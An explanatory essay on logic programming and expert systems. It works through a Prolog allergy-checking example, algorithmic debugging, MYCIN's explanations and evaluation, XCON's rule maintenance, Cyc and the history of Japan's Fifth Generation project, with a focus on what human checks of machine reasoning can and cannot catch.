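# What logic programming and the Fifth Generation project teach about verifiable reasoning systems

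## How a logic program reasons, and what can be checked

In logic programming, a person writes facts and if-then rules, and a machine derives answers from them. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built the first system for its main language, Prolog, in Marseille around 1972, drawing on Robert Kowalski's insight that a logical rule can also serve as a procedure for solving a problem. Researchers applied the idea to databases, language and law, and in 1982 Japan's government made it the basis of a ten-year national computing project, the Fifth Generation. Industry never adopted logic programming widely. Interest has revived because language models can now write the rules, or related formulas and proofs, and software that works by exact logic can then derive the answers or check the proofs.

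Logic programming was and still is attractive because a person can inspect the reasoning. Each answer comes with a derivation, the tree of facts and rule applications that leads to it. For someone overseeing such a system, the derivation is useful if it helps them catch errors they would otherwise miss. A toy program is enough to show how an answer can be wrong even when its derivation is valid.

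### Six lines and a query

The program below is for a kitchen that cooks for guests with allergies. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter is a variable, which can stand for anything.

```
1  contains(lasagne, pesto).
2  contains(pesto, cashews).
3  allergic(ana, cashews).
4  has(D, I)    :- contains(D, I).
5  has(D, I)    :- contains(D, X), has(X, I).
6  unsafe(D, P) :- allergic(P, I), has(D, I).
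```

Under rules 4 and 5, a dish contains its direct ingredients and whatever those ingredients contain, at any depth. Rule 6 makes a dish unsafe for a person allergic to anything it contains.

Is the lasagne unsafe for Ana? Prolog searches backwards from the question. The query `unsafe(lasagne, ana)` matches the conclusion of rule 6, which leaves two smaller questions: what is Ana allergic to, and does the lasagne have it? Fact 3 settles the first, with cashews. For the second, the machine tries rule 4, looks for a fact that lasagne contains cashews directly, finds none, and backs up to rule 5. Fact 1 supplies pesto as an ingredient, so the remaining question is whether pesto has cashews, and rule 4 with fact 2 answers it. The steps that worked form the derivation:

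```
unsafe(lasagne, ana)                    rule 6
├── allergic(ana, cashews)              fact 3
└── has(lasagne, cashews)               rule 5
    ├── contains(lasagne, pesto)        fact 1
    └── has(pesto, cashews)             rule 4
        └── contains(pesto, cashews)    fact 2
```

The dead end at rule 4 no longer appears. A cook who has never seen Prolog could go through the remaining steps line by line.

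### What the rules mean apart from the search

Each of the six lines is a Horn clause, a rule with at most one conclusion. Logic in general also allows alternatives in the conclusion. Kowalski's *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979) gives the example that a parent is male or female. Excluding such alternatives makes it easy to treat a rule as a procedure that establishes the conclusion by establishing the conditions. Strictly speaking, the machine proves things by refutation. It takes the query as a denial, "the lasagne is not unsafe for Ana", and searches for a contradiction between that denial and the program.

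The same rules can also be run forwards. For a set S of facts, let T(S) be the set of everything that some rule concludes in one step from members of S, counting a bare fact as a rule without conditions. The computation starts with the empty set and applies T repeatedly. The first round yields the program's three facts. The second adds that lasagne has pesto and that pesto has cashews. The third adds that lasagne has cashews and that pesto is unsafe for Ana, and the fourth adds that lasagne is unsafe for Ana. A fifth round adds nothing, so T(S) = S, with eight facts in S. This S is the least fixed point of T, the smallest set closed under the rules.

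Maarten van Emden and Kowalski proved in 1976 that for Horn clauses this set contains exactly the elementary facts that follow logically from the program. A backward search that eventually tries every branch can establish the same facts. So a reader can ignore the search and read the rules as plain statements about food, which is their declarative reading. Half of the theorem is soundness, which means that whatever the machine derives follows from its premises.

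The equation in Kowalski's title separates an algorithm's logic, which fixes what it means, from its control, or search strategy, which affects only its efficiency. Searching forwards or backwards gives the same answer to whether Zeus is a grandparent of Harmonia, but the forward search wastes effort on irrelevant truths (Zeus is male) and the backward search on hopeless questions (whose mother is Zeus?). Kowalski wanted control to provide the speed so that the logic could stay clear and obviously correct, but sometimes the logic that a person can check at a glance is not logic that a machine can run efficiently. The definition "Y is X sorted if Y is a permutation of X and Y is in order" is plainly right, but none of the strategies Kowalski considers makes it run acceptably. The rules for quicksort, a standard fast method, run well, but it takes some thought to see that they sort anything.

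### Silence as an answer

Horn clauses establish only positive facts. The negation of a fact can never follow from them, as the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out. Yet a kitchen also wants to know what Ana can eat, and a seventh rule seems to take care of that:

```
7  safe(D, P)   :- not unsafe(D, P).
```

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) named the closed-world assumption behind rules of this sort. Under it, a positive fact counts as false if no proof of it exists. Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) described how a machine can act on this assumption by inferring not-P once every possible attempt to prove P has failed. The two differ when an attempt never finishes. Given only the rules "p if q" and "q if p", p cannot be proved, so it is false under Reiter's assumption, but a backward search for p loops forever and concludes nothing.

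Suppose fact 2 is missing because the supplier began making the pesto with cashews and nobody updated the record. The search for `unsafe(lasagne, ana)` tries every rule and fails, so `safe(lasagne, ana)` succeeds. Nothing in the answer distinguishes it from a correct one. Its derivation applies rule 7 once, based on the failed search, and someone who checks every step will find each one valid because the error is a fact missing from the program.

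In a sense the logic is fine even here. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from a "completed" database, in which the rules for each relation also serve as its full definition, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". But the completed database includes a claim that nobody typed, that the kitchen's list of ingredients is exhaustive. That claim then belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to mean what people take it to mean. For some records the claim is reasonable. A railway timetable lists the trains that run, so passengers rightly infer that a train it doesn't list doesn't run. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, has a library program in which a book is available if no loan is on record, which gives the wrong answer if somebody has taken the book without checking it out.

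### Where Prolog leaves logic

The order of rules and conditions makes no difference in pure Horn-clause logic, but it matters in Prolog, which tries rules from top to bottom and conditions from left to right, following each path to its end before trying another. Programmers use this order, and they can also use an instruction called the cut to abandon alternatives that the search has not yet tried.

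A programmer might save time by putting a cut at the end of rule 4, so that the search stops after finding one ingredient. With all six original lines in place, the program still finds the lasagne unsafe for Ana. A colleague then tidies rule 6 by swapping its two conditions, which doesn't change its logical meaning. But the search now starts with the lasagne's ingredients. It finds pesto first, and the cut stops it before it reaches the cashews. Ana is not allergic to pesto, so `unsafe` fails, and the program concludes by rule 7 that the lasagne is safe.

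In *Logic Programming*, a lecture given in Tokyo, Robinson (1983) regretted Prolog's cut and compared his complaint to Edsger Dijkstra's famous one about the GOTO statement. Robinson, who invented the inference rule on which Prolog is based, granted that programmers need some way to prune a search, but he objected to mixing such instructions into the logical text because doing so makes the text harder to understand.

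A second departure breaks soundness even when the programmer does nothing to cause it. Before matching a variable with an expression, a sound system must check that the variable does not occur inside that expression. Most Prolog systems skip this test, called the occurs check, by default for speed. Suppose a program contains only the true statement that every number N is smaller than its successor, `smaller(N, s(N))`, and a user asks whether any number is smaller than itself, `smaller(X, X)`. The occurs check makes this query fail, because a match would need a number equal to its own successor, but many systems that skip the check answer yes.

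A logic program can also search forever. If rule 5 were `has(D, I) :- has(D, X), contains(X, I)`, its declarative reading would be just as good, but a query about an ingredient that the lasagne lacks would never return, because each attempt to prove `has` would start with another attempt to prove `has`.

Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog, avoids this by giving up expressive power. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) lists the differences. Datalog has constants and variables but no nested expressions such as `s(N)`. It allows negation only in layers, so the machine finishes computing a relation before any rule relies on a fact being absent from it. It also works forwards from the facts, which Ceri et al. (1989) describe as computing a least fixed point. This evaluation must end because the number of possible facts is finite and every round but the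 last adds at least one. The kitchen program, for example, has four constants and four two-place relations, so it has at most 4 × 4² = 64 possible facts. For the circular pair "p if q" and "q if p", Datalog returns an empty answer. A missing fact is as harmful in Datalog as in Prolog.

Solvers treat missing facts differently, as things that could be either true or false. A solver decides whether a set of constraints can all hold together. SAT solvers handle true/false variables, and SMT solvers also handle numbers and other types. To test whether a conclusion follows from the constraints, a user adds its negation and checks whether they can all still hold. Suppose the kitchen's rules were entered as ordinary implications, with fact 2 missing, and someone asked whether the lasagne must be safe. The solver would find a counterexample in which the pesto contains cashews, because nothing in the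 constraints rules that out. Anyone can check a counterexample by substituting its values into the constraints. A finding that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so many solvers write out a certificate that a separate, simpler program can verify. Proof assistants such as Lean go furthest in separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. A person or a language model may find the proof by any means, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

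### Finding the wrong rule by asking about conclusions

Algorithmic debugging is a procedure for finding which rule produced a wrong answer, once someone has noticed the error. Ehud Shapiro developed it in his 1982 doctoral thesis, which became a book the next year. The machine presents intermediate conclusions from the derivation, and a person judges each one true or false without needing to read the program.

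Drabent (2021), in *It's declarative*, retells one of Shapiro's examples, a faulty program for sorting a list by inserting its elements one at a time. For [2, 1, 3] it returns [2, 3, 1]. Here is the upper part of the derivation in words, with the person's verdicts:

```
sorting [2,1,3] gives [2,3,1]                 false
├── sorting [1,3] gives [3,1]                 false
│   ├── sorting [3] gives [3]                 true
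│   └── inserting 1 into [3] gives [3,1]      false
│       ├── 3 > 1                             true
│       └── inserting 1 into [] gives [1]     true
└── inserting 2 into [3,1] gives [2,3,1]      not asked
```

The search moves from each false conclusion to a false one it rests on, and stops at a false conclusion that rests entirely on true ones. For example, the program derives that inserting 1 into [3] gives [3, 1] because 3 is greater than 1 and inserting 1 into an empty list gives [1]. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the rule that joins them must be wrong. The search always finds such a rule because a derivation is finite, so the search must eventually reach a false conclusion with no false conclusion beneath it.

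The method cannot identify which part of the rule is wrong. Reversing the comparison would fix this rule, but Drabent shows that swapping two variables elsewhere in it would also work. The right repair depends on what the programmer intended.

Searching from the top down can take many questions in a large derivation. Shapiro's better strategy, divide and query, asks the person about a conclusion whose subtree holds about half of the remaining steps. If the person judges the conclusion true, the search drops that subtree. If they judge it false, the search continues only within that subtree. A well-balanced derivation of a million steps would need about 20 questions, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

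Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, measured this on actual programs, including several Java libraries. They made each node of a tree in turn the faulty one and had a computer supply the answers. In a tree of 4,619 nodes, Shapiro's strategy needed 13 questions on average, or about 0.28% of the nodes. Checking the nodes one by one from the bottom took about 2,310. The number of questions depends less on a tree's size than on its shape. Another tree had only 1,357 nodes but needed about 74 questions, presumably because few of its subtrees contained close to half of its nodes. Insa and Silva's own refinement of the strategy reduced that to 59. In the extreme case, where a conclusion rests directly on a thousand separate facts, the strategy cannot halve the tree.

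The simulated answers were also always correct, whereas people sometimes make mistakes. If someone judges each conclusion correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, then 13 answers in a row will all be right about half the time, and 74 in a row about 2% of the time. A single mistaken "true" can discard the subtree that contains the fault.

Algorithmic debugging is little used outside universities. Caballero and colleagues attribute this mainly to scale. Derivations can run to gigabytes, and the questions can also be very long. One user debugging a compiler was asked to judge a conclusion of more than 1,400 lines. Drabent stresses a different obstacle, that the method seemed to require a user who knows exactly what every intermediate result should be. In the branch marked "not asked", for example, the programmer never decided what inserting 2 into an out-of-order list should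 produce, and had no reason to. Drabent's remedy is a looser specification, which lets such cases pass during a search for wrong answers. Bigger machines ease the storage problem but are less help to the user, who may face only a dozen judgments but still has to know the subject well enough to make them.

Missing conclusions are harder to trace than false ones because the fault may be a gap rather than a wrong rule. The method can then only narrow the fault down to a relation with all its rules. Caballero and colleagues note that negation blurs the distinction, because a missing answer to one question can become a wrong answer to another. In the lasagne example, a missing answer for `unsafe` became a wrong answer for `safe`. A person who already doubted that verdict could follow the search down to the pesto and see that its ingredient list is too short, but debugging can't start until somebody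 notices a symptom.

### Three links

The process described so far starts with a formal question and ends with a formal answer. To answer a question asked in ordinary language, someone first has to translate it, and the facts it depends on, into logic. The machine then derives an answer, which is the only step a formal check covers. Finally, someone has to report the answer in words that a person can act on.

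*Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on joining language models to solvers, includes a session that shows all three. A user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. A language model writes the problem as constraints. The solver returns a list of nine numbers, a length of 1,564, and confirmation that no shorter tour exists. The model turns the numbers back into city names and gives the length in kilometres. The solver's guarantee of optimality is strong, but it applies only to the constraints and distances it was given. The software connecting the model to the solver checks each constraint's grammar and types as the model writes it, but these checks would not reveal that a city was missing or that the user had wanted travel time rather than distance.

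A faithful formalization keeps the meaning of the original text. Szeider calls stating the problem formally the first barrier to using solvers. For example, almost nobody can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, even though everyone can describe one. Language models have lowered that barrier a great deal. On 101 problems stated in words, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, produced a correct solution every time, while the best fixed sequence of prompts solved about 70%. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with a reference formalization that people had prepared, which usually doesn't exist outside a benchmark. Szeider's group had to clarify 31 of the problem statements and repair 19 of the reference formalizations, nearly one in five, even though the collection came largely from specialists' own libraries.

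The report can be wrong even when the other two links hold. In the kitchen, `safe(lasagne, ana)` means that the recorded facts and rules yield no proof of danger. A waiter who tells Ana that she can eat the lasagne is making a stronger claim than the derivation supports.

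## MYCIN and XCON: expert systems that could explain themselves

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to problems in their field. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972, advised doctors on blood infections and on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used from the early 1980s, worked out how to assemble the computers customers ordered. Neither used Prolog, but MYCIN, like Prolog, searched backwards from a question, and its designers wanted doctors to be able to follow its reasoning as the cook can follow the derivation about the lasagne. They assumed that no doctor would consult a program without being able to inspect its reasoning.

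### A rule and its explanation

MYCIN had about 500 rules. Rule 37 helps to identify a bacterium from laboratory results:

```
if    the organism is gram-negative
and   it is rod-shaped
and   it can grow with or without oxygen
and   the patient did not catch it in hospital
then  it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae     0.8
and   it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa             0.1
```

"Gram-negative" is the result of a standard laboratory stain, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The numbers show how strongly the conditions support each conclusion.

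When MYCIN needed a fact it could not derive, it asked the doctor, who could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, the program prints rule 37, listing the first three conditions as established and the fourth as still needed. A second WHY prints the rule one level up, which uses the organism's family to work out its identity. The command HOW goes down the tree of rules, showing how the program established a condition. The program cites rule 27 for the condition about oxygen, and for the one about the stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

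The program generated these explanations automatically by translating whichever rule it was applying into English. Rule authors built the rules from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template that the program used for the translation. An explanation could therefore cite only rules that had contributed to the result.

Each series of HOW questions ends at something a person typed, and MYCIN checked little of that. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Some questions also used words that the doctor and the rule's author might understand differently, such as whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". Lawyers call this difficulty open texture.

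### Adding up uncertain evidence

The numbers in the rules are certainty factors. Each measures how much the conditions change an expert's belief in the conclusion, on a scale from −1, where they rule it out, to 1, where they establish it. If the conditions are uncertain too, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by that of the least certain condition. In the consultation above, rule 27 supported the condition about oxygen with a factor of 0.8. If the other three conditions are certain, rule 37, whose own factor is 0.8, supports the Enterobacteriaceae with a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

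Prolog can stop at the first proof it finds, but MYCIN collected the evidence from every rule that applied. For two positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x), so the second rule closes a share y of the gap that the first one left. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 if the patient is taking steroids, and another gives it 0.75 if the patient has very few white blood cells. For a patient who meets the conditions of both, the total is

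0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.85

This arithmetic treats the two findings as independent evidence. But according to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), both rules rest on the same medical idea, that weakened immune defences allow bacteria already living in the body to cause an infection. The total therefore counts the weakness twice. Neither rule mentions immunity, so reading them does not show a doctor that they overlap.

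Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, traces such errors to a property that logical rules have and uncertain ones lack. Once the conditions of a logical rule hold, its conclusion follows, regardless of how anyone found out that they hold or what else is true. In Heckerman's counterexample, two neighbours may ring Mr Holmes to tell him that his burglar alarm is sounding. One call supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, and the two combine to 0.95. A rule that an alarm indicates a burglary, with a factor of 0.99, then gives a factor of 0.94 for a burglary.

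Now suppose that nobody rings, but the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The report supports an earthquake with 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with 0.95. The same burglary rule again gives 0.94. Each rule looks sensible by itself, but together they make news of an earthquake as good evidence of a burglary as two telephone calls. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries would not help, since it would lower Holmes's suspicion even when no alarm had sounded. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* instead favours belief networks, which use ordinary probabilities and record which facts depend on which.

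MYCIN's advice held up fairly well despite these faults. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten test patients' cases with every certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the recommended treatment changed for one patient. With only 0, ½ and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed for nine patients but the treatment changed for just three, probably because one drug often works against many organisms. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, also points out that most conclusions depended on a single rule, so the combining formula was seldom used.

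Results were more sensitive to small factors, because MYCIN disregarded any total of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each contributed 0.1 gave a total of 0.19 and had no effect, but a third raised the total to 0.27, enough for the conclusion to count. Victor Yu, the doctor who was writing the meningitis rules, relied on many such small contributions. In February 1976 Clancey objected in an email to the group that tuning numbers in this range meant a rule was no longer an independent piece of knowledge. Another member, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of Yu's rules.

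### The blinded evaluation

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the finished meningitis rules on ten difficult cases from a county hospital. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

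| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

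The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The hospital's own doctors also missed nothing, but they used more drugs. They prescribed two or three in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

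Disagreement among the judges helps explain why MYCIN won with a score of only 65%. MYCIN prescribed penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis, as four of the judges had independently done. The other four wanted a second antibiotic and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable, so this was one of the three cases in which MYCIN failed to win a majority.

The study shows that the rules gave good advice. The judges evaluated prescriptions without seeing the explanations, so the study does not show whether WHY and HOW would have improved oversight, as intended, by helping a doctor notice bad advice.

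The MYCIN team planned a trial on hospital wards but did not carry it out, and it stopped developing the infection rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, though other computers in the same building could have supplied some of them, and a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait until the program prompted for it. The program gave advice on only two narrow kinds of infection. Doctors at the teaching hospital where the team worked needed the help less than other doctors did, and perhaps did not want it. The team surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program, but explanations were evidently not enough to make MYCIN worth using.

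### A rule without its reason

Clancey came to doubt MYCIN's explanations after trying to teach with them. He was building GUIDON, a program to tutor medical students in MYCIN's rules, and he expected the explanation commands to do much of the teaching. His best-known example of why they couldn't is the rule that a patient under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. The rule had bothered him for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why such a simple rule was so hard to understand.

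MYCIN could show when it had applied the rule and which facts had triggered it. The reason for the rule was nowhere in the program:

```
a young child takes tetracycline
→ the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth
→ the teeth become permanently discoloured
→ this is an undesirable change to the body
→ do not give the drug
```

A doctor who knows the missing steps can judge when to break the rule. Stained teeth may be acceptable if a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work. With only the rule, a doctor can't tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. The derivation is valid either way, and asking WHY again shows only the rule above this one, not the reasons for this one.

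Other parts of the rules misled readers in subtler ways. One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. A student might conclude that alcoholism has different medical effects in adults, but the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age only to spare the doctor an odd question. MYCIN also asked about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. Clancey notes that human specialists often do have a purpose in how they order their questions. A student watching MYCIN might therefore look for a diagnostic strategy that wasn't there.

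Writing every reason into the rules would not clearly solve the problem. The tetracycline explanation could go as far as the chemistry of how the drug binds, and no level of detail suits every reader. Doctors themselves often follow sound rules that they struggle to justify. Clancey also doubted that a program that reasoned through each causal step would diagnose better, because experts skip those steps and many of the steps produce nothing observable. Still, he wrote a small program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. It explained, for example, that an alcoholic may inhale throat secretions, which carry bacteria to the lungs.

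Clancey writes in the *Notes* that in the 1970s he and his colleagues thought of such justifications as objective proof that a rule was right. By 1993 he saw them as after-the-fact accounts of why someone had written the rule, useful mainly to whoever later had to interpret or improve it. The Stanford group never published MYCIN's rules as a guide for doctors because, according to *Major Lessons*, the rules were "not readable as text" and made more sense in use than in isolation.

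### Cholera and the missing concepts

A rule can have a good reason behind it and still lead to a useless result. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes what happens if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera kills through diarrhoea and fluid loss, which need immediate treatment.

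If a doctor applied algorithmic debugging to this answer, the search would stop at the step from the organism and its drug sensitivity to a prescription, since both of those facts are right. But it is hard to see how to repair that step in MYCIN's own terms. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, drugs and treatments. It had none for illness or death, so nobody could add a rule that a treatment is worthless if the patient will not live long enough to complete it. A cook could have fixed the kitchen program by typing in the missing fact about pesto, but MYCIN had no vocabulary for stating the fact it lacked.

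McCarthy called systems like this brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. MYCIN did sometimes make a limit visible. It displayed "unrecognized response" when a user entered a bacterium discovered after the rules were complete, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, but it gave no such warning with its cholera advice.

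McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless. A physician would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for the treatment. When McCarthy asked experts whether it was appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it nowhere near ready because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. On either view, safety depended on the doctor's common sense. The explanation helps little here because it lists the facts MYCIN took into account, and the doctor needs to notice one it left out.

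### XCON and the cost of changing rules

*Major Lessons* calls acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. Specialists could rarely write good rules unaided, so programmers had to interview them, draft rules, run cases and revise. When specialists disagreed, the team had no method for reaching consensus and gave one person authority over all the rules. XCON illustrates these difficulties in a business that constantly changed its products.

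Digital let customers choose from many components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and decide which parts went in which cabinets and how to connect them. After attempts with conventional programs failed, the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote a rule-based system first known as R1 and later as XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98% and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the configurations would have been faulty, but such mistakes tend to come to light when technicians try to assemble the machine, if not before.

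XCON had a few hundred rules in 1979, more than 3,000 by the end of 1983 and 6,200 by 1987. About half of them changed every year as Digital brought out new components and withdrew old ones. By 1987, that meant about 3,100 changes a year, or a dozen each working day. The configurations remained satisfactory, but Digital's engineers found the rules harder and harder to change.

The difficulty came from how the rules worked together. XCON reasoned forwards, but not in the way that Datalog does. A Datalog rule only ever adds facts, so the order in which rules run makes no difference to the result. An XCON rule could also alter or delete what earlier rules had recorded. At each step the machine found all the rules whose conditions currently held, chose one, carried out its action and started again. Roughly speaking, it preferred rules that matched the newest information, and then rules with more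 conditions. Two simplified rules show the effect:

```
A  if    a disk drive has no place yet
   and   cabinet C has a free slot
   then  put the drive in C

B  if    a disk drive has no place yet
   and   cabinet C has a free slot
   and   C also holds the processor
   then  open a new cabinet
```

On its own, rule A puts the drive into any cabinet with a free slot. Once somebody adds rule B, this is no longer true of the cabinet that holds the processor, because B has an extra condition and goes first. The text of A has not changed and does not mention B. The new cabinet may in turn satisfy the conditions of rules about cables, power or floor space. An XCON rule thus describes what to do if no competing rule takes precedence, so an engineer has to know the competing rules to predict what it will do in practice. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. Few of them interact,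 but the text of a rule doesn't show which.

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". In the old system, programmers had often controlled the order of work by adding conditions that served only to delay a rule. RIME separated this control from knowledge about components. It divided the job into areas, such as placing devices in cabinets, and gave each rule a declared role within its area, for example proposing an option, rejecting one, or carrying out the choice. An engineer who added a disk drive could then see where the new rule belonged and which existing rules would compete with it. Clancey had recommended a similar separation for MYCIN, whose strategy was also implicit in the order of its rules and conditions.

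RIME made the interactions easier to find, but Digital kept introducing new products. In 1988, after the redesign had begun, the company still estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year. When its engineers assessed RIME in 1987, they were still rewriting XCON in it, so they could judge only its potential to make maintenance easier.

### Cyc, or writing down common sense

RIME was a way to maintain rules within one narrow field. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked on programs that make discoveries in mathematics, set out to fix the brittleness that McCarthy described. Lenat argued that expert systems failed at the edge of their speciality because they had no general knowledge to fall back on, and that the remedy was to write that knowledge down once for all of them. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American computer companies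 had formed partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In the 1990s Cyc moved to its own company, Cycorp.

Cyc's developers wrote down things that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them: dead people stay dead, a cup of coffee must be held upright, and nobody can be in two places at once. With enough such statements, a program could work out that a patient who may die of fluid loss within days needs more than a two-week course of tablets. The developers used a richer logic than Horn clauses so that they could also describe what people believe or want. They gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, so that vampires exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in that of everyday biology. Like Kowalski, they separated the content from the search. More than a thousand specialised modules, each fast at one type of inference, do most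 of the reasoning.

In the mid-1980s Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, most of them written by hand, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Cyc earned money from government agencies and companies, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to let medical researchers query patient databases. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn mainly by reading, but it never reached that stage. Because Cycorp kept most of the collection private and published few systematic tests, outsiders found it hard to judge how much common sense Cyc had.

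Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for Cyc in 2023, shortly before Lenat's death. They said that language models answer fluently but cannot be relied on to reason correctly or to give the true grounds for an answer. Cyc can lay out its argument step by step, with the source of each assertion, and can weigh arguments for and against a conclusion when no proof is available. They proposed combining the two, so that Cyc could check a model's output and the model could suggest new assertions for Cyc. They thought others could now use what had taken decades to build by hand.

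The claim about traceability is sound, and Cyc goes further than MYCIN, because a user who asks for the reason behind a rule is more likely to find it among Cyc's assertions. However, the collection is also part of the trusted base. A person can read the twenty assertions behind one answer, but checking whether Cyc has left out something relevant, as MYCIN did with cholera, would mean reading all the rest. At one assertion a minute, reading 24.5 million would take about 200 working years.

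## The Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to build machines that could reason much faster with the knowledge they had, whereas Cyc was an attempt to give machines more knowledge. MITI's Fifth Generation project spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years on computers, languages and an operating system for logic programming. The project met its target for speed, but few people outside it used the results. During the project, its researchers switched to a different kind of logic programming, in which a failed search no longer shows that there is no answer.

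### The plan of 1981

Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to ever denser chips, but the fifth was to differ in how it worked. Koichi Furukawa, who led the design group for the project's main language, recounts the project's history in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). About a hundred committee members planned it in more than a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They proposed a machine that would draw inferences from a store of knowledge and act as an "intelligent assistant for human activities". It would have about a thousand processors working in parallel, and a logic programming language would link the hardware to the software.

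The plan also set a speed target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. One logical inference is roughly one application of a rule or fact, so the derivation showing that the lasagne is unsafe for Ana contains six. David H. D. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, puts the best Prolog systems of the time at 40,000 per second. The planners therefore wanted a machine 2,500 to 25,000 times as fast.

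MITI also had a diplomatic motive. Other countries accused Japan of living off imported ideas, and the ministry wanted a project whose original research would benefit everyone. It published interim results, invited foreign researchers and eventually gave the software away. Warren, at the University of Bristol, thought the original announcement was broad and fuzzy, with some grandiose aims. He believed the resulting hype raised expectations the project could never have met.

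The planners guessed that logic programming could connect knowledge to parallel hardware. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski credits the project with seeing logic programming's value for databases and software specification as well as for artificial intelligence, and its potential for parallel machines. That potential comes from the declarative reading. Because the rules about the lasagne mean the same in any order, a machine could in principle work on several rules, or several conditions of one rule, at once without changing what follows from them.

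### From PSI to PIM

MITI and the computer manufacturers set up a laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), in April 1982. It opened with about 40 researchers, most of whom the manufacturers lent for three years at a time. The number rose to about 100, according to Kazunori Ueda's lecture *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages", 2018). Michard counted about 200 people in 1992, including foreign visitors. MITI paid for all the research, and its annual funding rose from 400 million yen in 1982 to 7.2 billion in 1991. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

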